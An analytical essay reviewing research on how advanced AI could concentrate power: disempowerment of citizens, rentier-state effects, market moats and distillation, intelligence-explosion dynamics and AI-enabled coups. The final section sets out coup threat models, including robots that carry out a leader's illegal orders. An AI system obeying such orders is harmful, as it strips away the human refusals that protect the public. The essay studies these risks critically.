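People usually hope that one institution will correct the failures of another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state would only shift the burden if it replaced lost wages with an income funded by taxes on AI profits. A government that once relied on its citizens' taxes would become the source of their income. It would then have economic leverage over citizens, who would have lost theirs over the state.

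"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than now, but have little influence over where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until some people can't afford necessities. The economy could look healthy in both cases, because GDP would count the output of machines serving other machines.

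*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people slowly lose influence. A slow loss gives people time to notice it and interrupt the progress while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that anyone who holds back loses to someone who doesn't. Their argument is strong for a small firm in a competitive market but weaker for a large state, since states sometimes give up useful technologies, as Germany did with nuclear power. States find this much harder when they think a military rival will carry on.

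### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on where governments and companies get their money. A government that lives on taxes from many kinds of work has a financial reason to provide schools, roads and reliable courts, because educated people with good infrastructure produce more that it can tax. A "rentier state", which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, has less reason to provide these. Many resource-rich countries have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have the same effect, whether it reaches the state through taxes or stays with the companies.

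Research on oil states supports part of this comparison, but the results vary. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, each country earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s, when both were very poor. Oman built up public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

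Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's rulers did. Acemoglu and Robinson give a similar account of Germany, where the elite offered welfare while keeping political power. If Eibl and Hertog are right, easy revenue alone does not determine how a government treats its people, and the government's fear of them matters a great deal. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would secure welfare with advanced AI, because rulers could return to repression once the threat had passed, and AI surveillance and armed drones might prevent it from arising.

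AI could weaken people's bargaining power more than oil does, because advanced AI could replace the human soldiers and officials whom oil states still need. Oil states also have a reason to develop other industries because their reserves run out, and AI would not run out. But rivals can build competing AI models and drive down the profits, while nobody can build a second Saudi oilfield.

The three accounts imply different remedies. If Drago and Laine are right, a well-run democracy could tax AI and look after its citizens. In Carvalho's scenario, the owners of AI would see little reason to let the government collect the tax. Kulveit and colleagues could still expect citizens to lose control over what the government does, even if it collects the tax and pays it out fairly.

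### Norway's oil

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Oil provides about 30% of the government's revenue, according to Drago and Laine, yet the country remains a stable democracy with one of the world's highest standards of living. It puts its oil income into a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil, and it already had an honest civil service, working courts and a press that scrutinised the government. Having these institutions first seems to matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries which were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for established democracies that develop AI, but much less so for people in authoritarian states.

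However, Norway is only a partial test of the argument. Most of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and it still needs people to work, staff its offices and serve in its army. A Norwegian government that turned on its citizens would face strikes and disobedience as well as angry voters. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income that doesn't come from its citizens' work, but no country has yet tested whether democracy can survive when the government hardly needs its citizens.

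### Votes, property and a basic income

People without jobs would still have votes at first, and many would have savings or a home. Pensioners show how much votes can achieve. Carvalho reports that poverty among older Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and that research attributes the whole decline to higher Social Security payments. Governments now find these pensions expensive but dare not abolish them.

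Pensioners are an imperfect test, because they live among working people who pay for their pensions and expect to receive one later. Pensioners also need the government to keep holding fair elections. Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. Their 1999 paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, drops that assumption. In its model, democracy redistributes money from the rich, which gives them a motive for a coup, and democracy is less likely to last in very unequal societies. AI that increased inequality would strengthen that motive, and AI that replaced soldiers could make a coup easier.

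Property has similar weaknesses. Someone with a large portfolio of shares could live off the profits of AI, but many people own little besides their home, and some don't own a home. Owners also rely on courts and police to enforce their claims against anyone stronger.

The usual proposal for people without other income is a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has described a future "Digital Athens" in which machines do the work that slaves did in ancient Athens and everyone is free for higher pursuits. Carvalho objects that this assumes democratic institutions will survive. Once elites no longer depended on other people's work, they would have no material reason to fund a basic income, and they might also dismantle existing public schools, healthcare and pensions.

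The franchise model supports this doubt. A basic income introduced while workers can still strike would resemble the payments elites made in years of unrest. If automation then ended the threat for good, the original bargain would give governments no reason to keep paying. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind countries that didn't.

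But elites need less persuading when a concession costs them little. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women won the vote mainly because values changed, not because of a threat of revolution, and they note that this moved little money from rich to poor. If AI made an economy many times richer, a decent income for everyone might cost the owners so small a share of their wealth that they would provide it out of ordinary decency, habit or fear of trouble. Carvalho's scenario has no such boom, and GDP could even shrink, so the disagreement about basic income is partly about growth. Even if the payment were generous, the people who received it might be unable to do anything if it stopped.

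### Can wages rise while labour's share falls?

Labour's share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) shows that a fall in this share can make workers better off, although many people treat it as a sign that workers are losing out.

The average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per worker. If each worker produces 100 and labour's share is 60%, the average wage is 60. If automation cuts the share to 50% but raises output per worker to 150, the wage rises to 75. Autor and Kausik estimate that at the current ratio of capital to labour, a lower share would raise average wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. For the United States, they estimate that each 1% fall in the share raises wages by about 2.4%, and that the falling share produced around 16% of real wage growth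 between 1954 and 2019.

Autor and Kausik's result assumes a competitive economy. If labour's share falls because dominant firms charge more or pay less, wages can fall with it. The American data also end in 2019, before today's AI models existed. More importantly, wages cannot keep rising as labour's share falls to zero, because a zero share of any output is a zero wage. Beyond some point, further automation must hurt workers. In Autor and Kausik's formula, that point lies between no automation and full automation, and depends on how much capital there is per worker.

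Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Rising wages over the next few years would therefore fit both the optimistic and the pessimistic view. They would still be good for workers while they lasted, since employers who pay workers more usually have more to lose when those workers leave.

Autor and Kausik cite official American figures showing that labour's share of income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Besides technology, the possible causes they list include globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of dominant firms. The trend depends heavily on how labour's share is defined, and Kulveit and colleagues say it stayed near 60% for over a century. By either account, workers still received more than half of national income in 2019, and the economy still depended heavily on them.

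However, labour's share of national income does not measure how much damage a strike would do. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny fraction of that income but can ground every flight in a country. If a few essential tasks still required people, those workers could keep considerable leverage even if labour's total share became small. The rest of the population would benefit only if those workers used their leverage on its behalf.

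Employers can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone. If they used AI to avoid hiring, people looking for their first job would lose bargaining power before established staff did, because applicants, unlike employees, have no work to withhold.

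## Will the gains go to a few developers or be competed away?

The developer of the best AI model can keep its profits only while rivals can't sell something nearly as good for less. Investors call anything that stops those rivals a moat. A moat might be the cost of building a model, a secret method, control of chips or customers, or help from a government. It also gives the developer power beyond money, because the developer can threaten to stop serving customers who have nowhere else to go.

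### What a leader can charge

Suppose a firm would save 40 a year by using the leading model. A rival's model would save it 32 and costs 2, which would leave the firm 30 better off. The leader can therefore charge at most 10, because the firm would do better with the rival at any higher price. Without a rival, the leader could charge up to 40.

The most the leader can charge is the rival's price plus the extra amount its own model saves the firm, here 2 + 8 = 10. Its power depends on its advantage over the next best option, not on the model's total usefulness. If both models improved enough to save the firm another 100 a year, the leader still couldn't charge more than 10.

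This limit rises once the firm has reorganised itself around the leader's model. If switching to the rival would cost 6 in new software and retraining, the leader could charge 16. If there were no rival, and the firm would have to spend 15 to rehire the people who used to do the work, the leader could charge up to 55, which is more than the model saves. Economists call it a hold-up problem when one side demands better terms after the other has made a commitment that is expensive to undo. Carvalho expects AI companies to use hold-up to capture much of the profit in fields such as accounting, customer support and consulting. Firms that anticipate this can sign long contracts, use two suppliers or keep some of their staff, but these precautions cost money and the contracts eventually end.

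Competition limits the threat of refusing service in the same way. If the leader charges only 4, the firm is 36 better off, and losing access would reduce that to 30. The firm would give up at most 6 to keep access, whether in cash or in favours such as dropping a lawsuit. With no rival, it could lose its entire gain. Carvalho adds that an AI company could secretly give a disfavoured customer worse service, which the customer would struggle to prove. He also thinks that American AI companies could gain the leverage workers once had, because withdrawing the systems that do a foreign country's work could cause the equivalent of a national strike there.

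### Why size helps

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost of a large AI model into three parts: a high fixed cost for the initial training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each use, and a low cost for each answer. This creates economies of scale. If a model costs $1 billion to train, the training cost per customer is $100 with ten million customers and $10 with a hundred million. Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because they can spread the cost of one model over many industries by using it to check code, edit text and plan holidays.

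Korinek and Vipra report that the computing used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year for 15 years, and that spending on it roughly tripled each year. When costs grow faster than the market, fewer developers can survive. If customers pay $60 billion a year above the cost of running the models, the market can support six developers that each spend $10 billion a year on new models, but only two that each spend $30 billion. The market for AI is also growing fast, and Korinek and Vipra couldn't say whether it or training costs would grow faster.

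They also compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s. Many of those companies competed at a loss for years, until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Today's AI price war might end the same way. But AI lacks one of the main reasons the platforms became dominant, because a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join.

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) predicted that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead of every other model. But by November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

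A company that can't dominate the market for models might still dominate through vertical integration, or owning several stages of production. Google designs its own AI chips, trains models on them and builds the models into its office software. Customers can benefit, because a single owner doesn't add a separate profit margin at each stage. But LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* warns that a cloud company with its own models could favour them over competitors' models. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that models that seem to compete may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

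This dependence could remove the protection that a rival gives customers. Suppose the leader in the example also owns the data centres that the rival rents, and raises the rent until the rival has to charge 12 instead of 2. The leader can then charge 20 for its own model without improving it. Barnett (2026) is less worried, because big platforms compete with each other at every stage and also with specialists. This is convincing as long as the rival can move to another platform's data centres and those have room.

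### With and without a moat

In Carvalho's first scenario, advanced AI continues to require huge investment and secret knowledge. Governments want to stay ahead of China and badly need economic growth, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy, copyright and privacy. They also finance the companies, protect them from spies and restrict competition. They restrict competition partly because it reduces the profits that pay for research, and partly because a government in a race cares most about having the single best model, whereas investors may prefer to fund several cheaper ones.

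With state backing, the companies could borrow more cheaply than other firms and buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and software firms. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole". As people lost their jobs, income tax revenue would fall, and the government would have to negotiate with the AI companies over how to replace it. That would give the companies influence over public spending. As an early example of the government picking winners, Carvalho cites Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025. The announcement shows political support for certain companies, but not that the government kept their rivals out.

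In the second scenario, advanced AI is cheap to develop and run. Carvalho thought the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 had made this much more likely. If small organisations could run equally good AI on their own computers, no supplier could gain much by refusing to serve them, and every country could have its own systems. Governments might still limit competition by restricting who may develop or use AI, for example to keep weapons technology from terrorists.

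Carvalho argues that even if model developers have no lasting advantage over their competitors, profits could concentrate in the companies that build applications on top of the models. In the late 1990s, investors expected Cisco and other suppliers of internet equipment to make enormous profits, but Google, Facebook and Amazon gained more from the internet. An application company that used AI agents instead of staff could also grow very quickly after gaining a small advantage.

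The comparison is plausible for applications that connect people, such as marketplaces, because each new user makes them more valuable to the others. It is weaker for ordinary software, because AI makes software cheaper to write and should make it easier for competitors to copy. Model developers also sell applications themselves, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, so they might collect the profits whether those come from models or applications.

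### The natural monopoly dispute

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. Railways are a classic example, because a second track along the same route would cost a great deal and carry few extra passengers. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that monopolies or small groups of firms already control parts of the AI supply chain. They also think machine learning has features of a natural monopoly.

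Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give several reasons to disagree. The first is that training costs little compared with the size of the market. They estimate that OpenAI could spend about $1 billion on training a model and $5 billion on running it, and take in more than $10 billion. They acknowledge that the leading companies lose a lot of money, but attribute the losses to investment in research and growth. This answer is incomplete, because research is also a fixed cost if a company must keep paying for it to stay near the front.

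Their second reason is that followers can catch up cheaply, partly because better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every eight months. At that rate, a competitor that waited two years could train an equally good model for about an eighth of the original cost. Performance also rises slowly with computing power. If it grew in proportion to the tenth root of computing power, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would achieve about 79% of its performance, and the leader would need roughly a thousand times as much computing power to double its own.

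Goldstein and Salib also doubt that companies with more users will build better models. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning (scored practice), which requires good problems and realistic practice environments more than records of customers' chats. Finally, customers have different tastes and needs. A company might pay for one model better at code and another better at mathematics, so both developers could survive.

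Goldstein and Salib go too far when they write that a model as good as the world's best is cheap to train six months later. If costs halve every eight months, they fall by only about 40% in six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates a faster rate of about sixfold a year, but even that would reduce a $1 billion training cost only to about $400 million. Goldstein and Salib's main example, DeepSeek's V3, cost just over $5 million to train, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4, but it appeared 21 months after GPT-4. At the sixfold rate, costs would fall about 23-fold in that time, which is close to the actual difference. Efficiency gains therefore make imitation cheap after a year or two, so a follower only a few months behind has probably spent heavily or copied something.

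If Goldstein and Salib are right about competition, AI companies could be enormous without being very profitable. They imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in revenue but a profit margin of 1%, like a grocery chain. Each would make $100 billion in profit, a smaller share of world output than Google's profits are today. Most of the gains would go to others, though Goldstein and Salib accept that a chip maker with market power might take those gains.

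Such companies would be powerful even with low profits, and Goldstein and Salib themselves call them "immensely powerful". Each one's revenue would equal about 1.5% of world output, compared with 0.6% for Amazon in 2025. A customer refused by one company could turn to the other three, but might have no good alternative if all four refused together, perhaps because a government told them to.

Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* argues that after several years of investigations, there is still little sign of lasting market power or harm to competition. This is evidence against claims that a monopoly already exists, but weaker evidence about the future, since online platforms also competed fiercely for years before a few came to dominate.

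### How far behind are the followers?

The best test of whether a developer has a lasting advantage is how quickly rivals catch up. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, compared models' benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

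METR's time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so a model three months behind the leader could handle tasks only about 56% as long, or roughly 15 hours instead of 27. This conversion is rough because Raschka and METR used different tests. But it shows that a follower can fall further behind in capability even if it stays the same number of months behind.

The gap also depends on the field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimates a lag about twice as long for cybersecurity. Part of such a lag may be deliberate. According to The Next Web, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That decision can't explain Epoch's estimate, though, because Epoch published it a week before Moonshot released the model.

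A longer lag in cybersecurity matters because the second-best model may be worth much less there. A company that needs help drafting letters will do nearly as well with a slightly weaker model. But if attackers have the leading model and a bank is defending itself with an older one, having the best model could be worth a great deal to the bank. Its developer could then charge the bank far more than it could charge the company drafting letters.

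Comparisons of public models leave out the ones that developers keep to themselves. If a leading company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower that seems three months behind is six months behind. Followers may have unreleased models too, and comparisons of open-weight models leave out the closed models that some Chinese companies sell. Customers can't buy an unreleased model, so it doesn't let its developer raise prices. It is mainly valuable for the work it does inside the company, including research that could extend the company's lead.

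### Copying by distillation

Distillation is one way for followers to catch up. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer's model can acquire some of the stronger model's abilities without the developer learning how the other company created them, and without repeating all of that company's failed experiments.

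In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an American official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defend it as a standard technique. None of these people is neutral, and nobody has published a measurement of how far behind the Chinese models would be without distillation.

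Distillation makes a lead hard to keep, because a company that sells access to its model also sells the answers that a rival needs to copy it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation in their terms of use. They could also screen customers more strictly or keep their best models private, but either would cost them sales. A follower that relies on distillation, however, has to wait for the leader to release a model and would lose its source if the leader stopped releasing them.

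### Chips or secrets?

China's shortage of advanced chips offers some evidence on whether access to chips protects leading developers from competition. Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, so it doesn't measure the gap between the countries. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more electricity for the same work. Despite the shortage, a Chinese company has come within three months of the best public models.

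A shortage of chips may limit how many customers a follower can serve more than it limits the quality of its model. A cheap rival can't hold down the leader's price if it has no capacity for new customers. Releasing the model's weights partly solves this problem, since cloud companies elsewhere can then run the model on their own chips, but those companies would earn much of the money. The shortage may also ease, since DeepSeek says Huawei's newest chips already handle a substantial share of the live traffic for one of its models.

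Anthropic has given the strongest evidence that methods matter more than computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best of their time, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each. Kaplan added that outsiders have typically overestimated how much computation its models used. Only Anthropic can see its training records, but they are better evidence than outside estimates.

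If Kaplan is right, a rival that knew Anthropic's methods could train a comparable model without a record-breaking data centre. The main barrier would then be secrets, which are hard to keep. An employee can take one to a new job, a spy can steal it, or another team can discover it independently. The leading companies have tried to protect themselves by publishing less. Korinek and Vipra note that most developers shared their research quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that competition then put an end to this.

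But secrets have an advantage over hardware as a barrier to competitors, who can't buy a method that its owner won't sell. With enough money, they can order chips or rent a data centre, unless export controls forbid it. Finding new methods also takes many experiments, which use a lot of computing power, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

A single secret is therefore probably a weaker moat than a large data centre, because it can leak in a day and can't be made secret again. A company that keeps discovering new methods could have a stronger moat than either, if it finds them faster than the old ones leak. The three-month gap suggests that leaders have not managed this so far, at least with the models they sell. Distillation complicates that conclusion, because it lets followers copy a method's results without learning the method.

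### What a monopoly would do to wages

Economists have begun to model what would happen to workers if one company controlled the supply of AI. In two recent models, the company would overcharge, but the models lead to different conclusions about the workers it replaces.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, consider workers whose tasks AI can do equally well, such as routine coding. These workers' wages can't stay above the price of AI. If AI does an hour's work for $12, an employer won't pay a person more than $12 for it. If a monopolist raised the price to $18, the wage could stay as high as $18. By charging more, a monopoly slows the spread of AI and gives these workers some protection. It also holds back the wages of the engineers who build AI, so pay is less unequal than under competition.

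The economy produces less under a monopoly, which leaves less to share. Jackson and Kanik also find that when AI first spreads, the monopolist's profits are too small for a tax on them to compensate the workers who lose out, so the government would have to tax the AI engineers as well. Later, the profits grow large enough that taxing them alone would cover the whole cost.

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study a country that imports its AI from a foreign monopolist. The monopolist can charge a fee for each use and a fixed fee for access. The usage fee raises its customers' running costs, and the access fee discourages new firms from starting, which leaves consumers with less choice. If the government limits only one fee, the monopolist raises the other. Workers who lose their jobs crowd into other industries and push down wages there,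 while the monopolist's profits leave the country.

In one version of the model, displaced workers suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". Cheap AI first reduces the wages of less skilled workers. If AI becomes cheap enough to replace skilled workers too, the industry that uses it may again depend relatively heavily on less skilled workers. A higher AI price then shrinks that industry and its demand for these workers, so their wages fall a second time.

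The models differ because expensive AI helps people who compete with it directly, but can hurt people whose employers need it to stay in business. Both kinds of worker exist, and neither model includes an estimate of how many there are of each. The models also differ in where the profits go. The United States could tax a domestic monopolist and pay its workers, but most countries would be buying from a foreign one, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model. Carvalho expects these countries to struggle to tax American AI companies, which could shift their profits to tax havens.

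## Could one company or government pull decisively ahead?

A company or government would be decisively ahead if everyone else together lacked the means to resist it. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public ones, and a lead that short gives its holder little power over anyone. The same lead could give far more power if AI systems did most AI research, because three months might then bring as much progress as two or three years do now.

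### The research feedback loop

AI that speeds up AI research helps produce better AI, which speeds up the research further. If this loop squeezed years of progress into months or less, researchers would call it an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good discussed the idea in the 1960s, but AI has only recently begun to do much of the work at the companies that build it.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a loop that runs through software alone, with better algorithms, data and code running on the same chips. A company can use better software almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years to build. Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among those who wrote the paper.

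The loop would begin with an enormous workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's computers could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way would make that 2 million or 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. It also measures hours of work rather than good ideas, and millions of copies of one model might keep producing the same idea.

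A workforce of that size would speed research up, but the pace would keep rising only if each improvement made the next one come sooner. Working against this, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The balance is measured by the returns to research effort, or r, which is roughly the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good provides about twice as much effort. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, because the extra effort more than doubles the software's quality again, and slows if r is below 1.

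In the model that Chan and colleagues use, software quality A grows at the rate dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is research effort, λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate increases over time only if λ is larger than β, which means r = λ/β is above 1.

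Averages from three areas of AI research give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the next would take about 3.4 and the ninth about half a month. All nine would take about 17 months, after which AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today.

### How a lead in months grows

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years, and that their products are fairly interchangeable. But if AI enormously accelerated AI research, she argues, the same gap in time would become a much larger gap in capability. Similarly, two cars that pass a sign one minute apart are 500 metres apart at 30 kilometres an hour and 2 kilometres apart at 120.

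The effect is stronger for AI than for cars because AI capability compounds. If it doubles at a steady pace, the leader has 2^(L/D) times the follower's capability, where L is the leader's head start in time and D is the doubling time.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a one-month lead | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
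| 1.5 months | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 8 times |
| Half a month | 4 times | 64 times |

The top row uses the current doubling time of METR's time horizons. The bottom row's doubling time of half a month is close to the pace that Chan and colleagues' model reaches after 17 months. In that model, a three-month lead would make the leader's software about 1.6 times as good as the follower's near the start and about 14 times as good after 17 months. The later figure is below the table's 64 times because progress was slower during part of the preceding three months. The advantage would reach 64 times only if doublings every half month continued for three months.

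These calculations also assume that the follower stays exactly three months behind. A follower with fewer chips would probably fall further behind, because its loop would run more slowly. If the leader stopped selling its best model, the follower could no longer copy that model by distillation, though leaked secrets could still help it catch up. Cotra stresses that the outcome depends heavily on how fast AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them.

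### Why capability is not the same as power

A leader whose AI is 64 times better on some measure does not have 64 times as much power, and the figure itself depends on what is being measured. For example, two models might score 97% and 99% on a benchmark even though one can handle tasks 64 times as long. If "better" means more efficient to run, the leader can run 64 times as many AI workers on the same number of chips, but a rival with 64 times as many chips could run just as many.

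Power in Stead and Hobbs' sense also depends on what the leader wants and who opposes it. A company could have AI systems that are brilliant at military strategy and still have no soldiers. A government with nuclear missiles could deter a much more capable opponent, unless that opponent found a way to disable the missiles.

A small advantage can sometimes be decisive. An attacker who finds one flaw the defender missed may get into an entire network. Cotra compares AI to the car, which police needed once criminals had it. As attackers use AI to find software flaws, commit fraud or direct drones, defenders will need AI of similar quality. Cotra thinks a company would become dangerous when other companies' systems were too weak to protect people from its own. People would then have to rely on that company's AI for protection against the same AI, for example using Claude to defend against Claude.

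### Could progress accelerate that much?

The estimates of r are too uncertain to settle the matter. The central values for the three areas of research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of them the 90% ranges extend down to about 0.7 and 0.4, where progress would fade. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to the added computing power, which would make the estimates too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and this omission would make the estimates too low.

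Economists have tested equations like these mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than AI progress. Taken literally, the doublings described above would add up to infinite progress in under 19 months. That is impossible, so r must fall below 1 at some point, but nobody knows how much progress would happen before then.

A shortage of chips could stop the loop much earlier. AI research needs both thinking and computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, examines how far one can replace the other. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a week. A million extra AI researchers could choose those experiments more carefully, but they couldn't run more of them. They would help far more if they could learn the same things from small experiments, because the same chips could run thousands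 of those.

However, small experiments can be misleading. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones, so a team that tested it only at small scale might have rejected it. Chan and colleagues conclude from Whitfill and Wu's analysis that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest runs by the same proportion. Researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and AI might get better at this. The companies have data that could settle whether experiments have to grow this way, but they have published little of it.

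Experiments and training also take time. A large training run can last three months or more, so six doublings in three months would have to fit within one run. They would have to come mostly from repeated improvements to existing models or from much shorter training. Both are possible, but Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much either could contribute. Tasks that AI can't do would also slow the loop, although theoretical work suggests the loop could still take off if companies automated those tasks quickly enough.

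Even a superhuman AI engineer would have to wait for tests, permits, suppliers and new factories when building physical things. Robots might eventually do much of the physical work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production could reduce to less than $1. But today's robots can't match people at every task, and producing millions of them would take time. A sudden lead would therefore probably matter first in hacking and persuasion, which need few physical goods, and later in weapons.

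Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes this passage but advises readers to ignore the companies' warnings because they keep releasing stronger models. Those releases are a good reason to doubt the companies' intentions, but a weaker reason to doubt Amodei's description of the research, which he can observe and outsiders can't. His claim might also please investors, which gives him a possible motive to overstate it.

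Chan and colleagues wrote in the same month that the productivity gains were not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close. Both accounts could be right, because AI can speed up research without starting a self-sustaining loop. METR's time horizons at first doubled about every seven months and now double every three or four. To double every half month, they would have to grow about seven times faster than they do now. A doubling time of one or two months requires fewer favourable assumptions and would still make a three-month lead much more valuable than it is today.

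### Why rulers need supporters

Technology alone would not put a company or a president in charge of a country. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson explains how people have seized power without AI.

Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that the success of a military coup depends on what soldiers expect each other to do. Few want to fight their own colleagues, so most will join whichever side they think is going to win. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the army is already behind them. They may also call the generals to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Even a tenth of the army could succeed this way, even if the other soldiers disliked the plotters, as long as they didn't know that their colleagues felt the same.

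People who seize power then need the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it eventually handed power back. Established democracies rarely have military coups, partly because their soldiers expect each other to obey the law.

An executive coup is slower. An elected leader fills the courts and legislature with loyalists and removes limits on their power one by one until nobody can legally stop them. Davidson's clearest example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Democracies seem more vulnerable to this kind of coup, but the leader still needs many helpers, who usually want a justification they can believe in, and some of them will refuse to take part in the worst abuses.

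### Three ways to do without them

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three ways AI could replace those helpers. The paper is about systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can control combat robots.

A leader could openly demand an AI workforce loyal to him or her. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a military rival hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Human soldiers might refuse those orders, but robots with identical training would all obey, and the leader would not have to persuade, pay or frighten them. After a coup, AI workers could keep the economy running through a general strike. The leader could also replace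 the allies who helped at the start.

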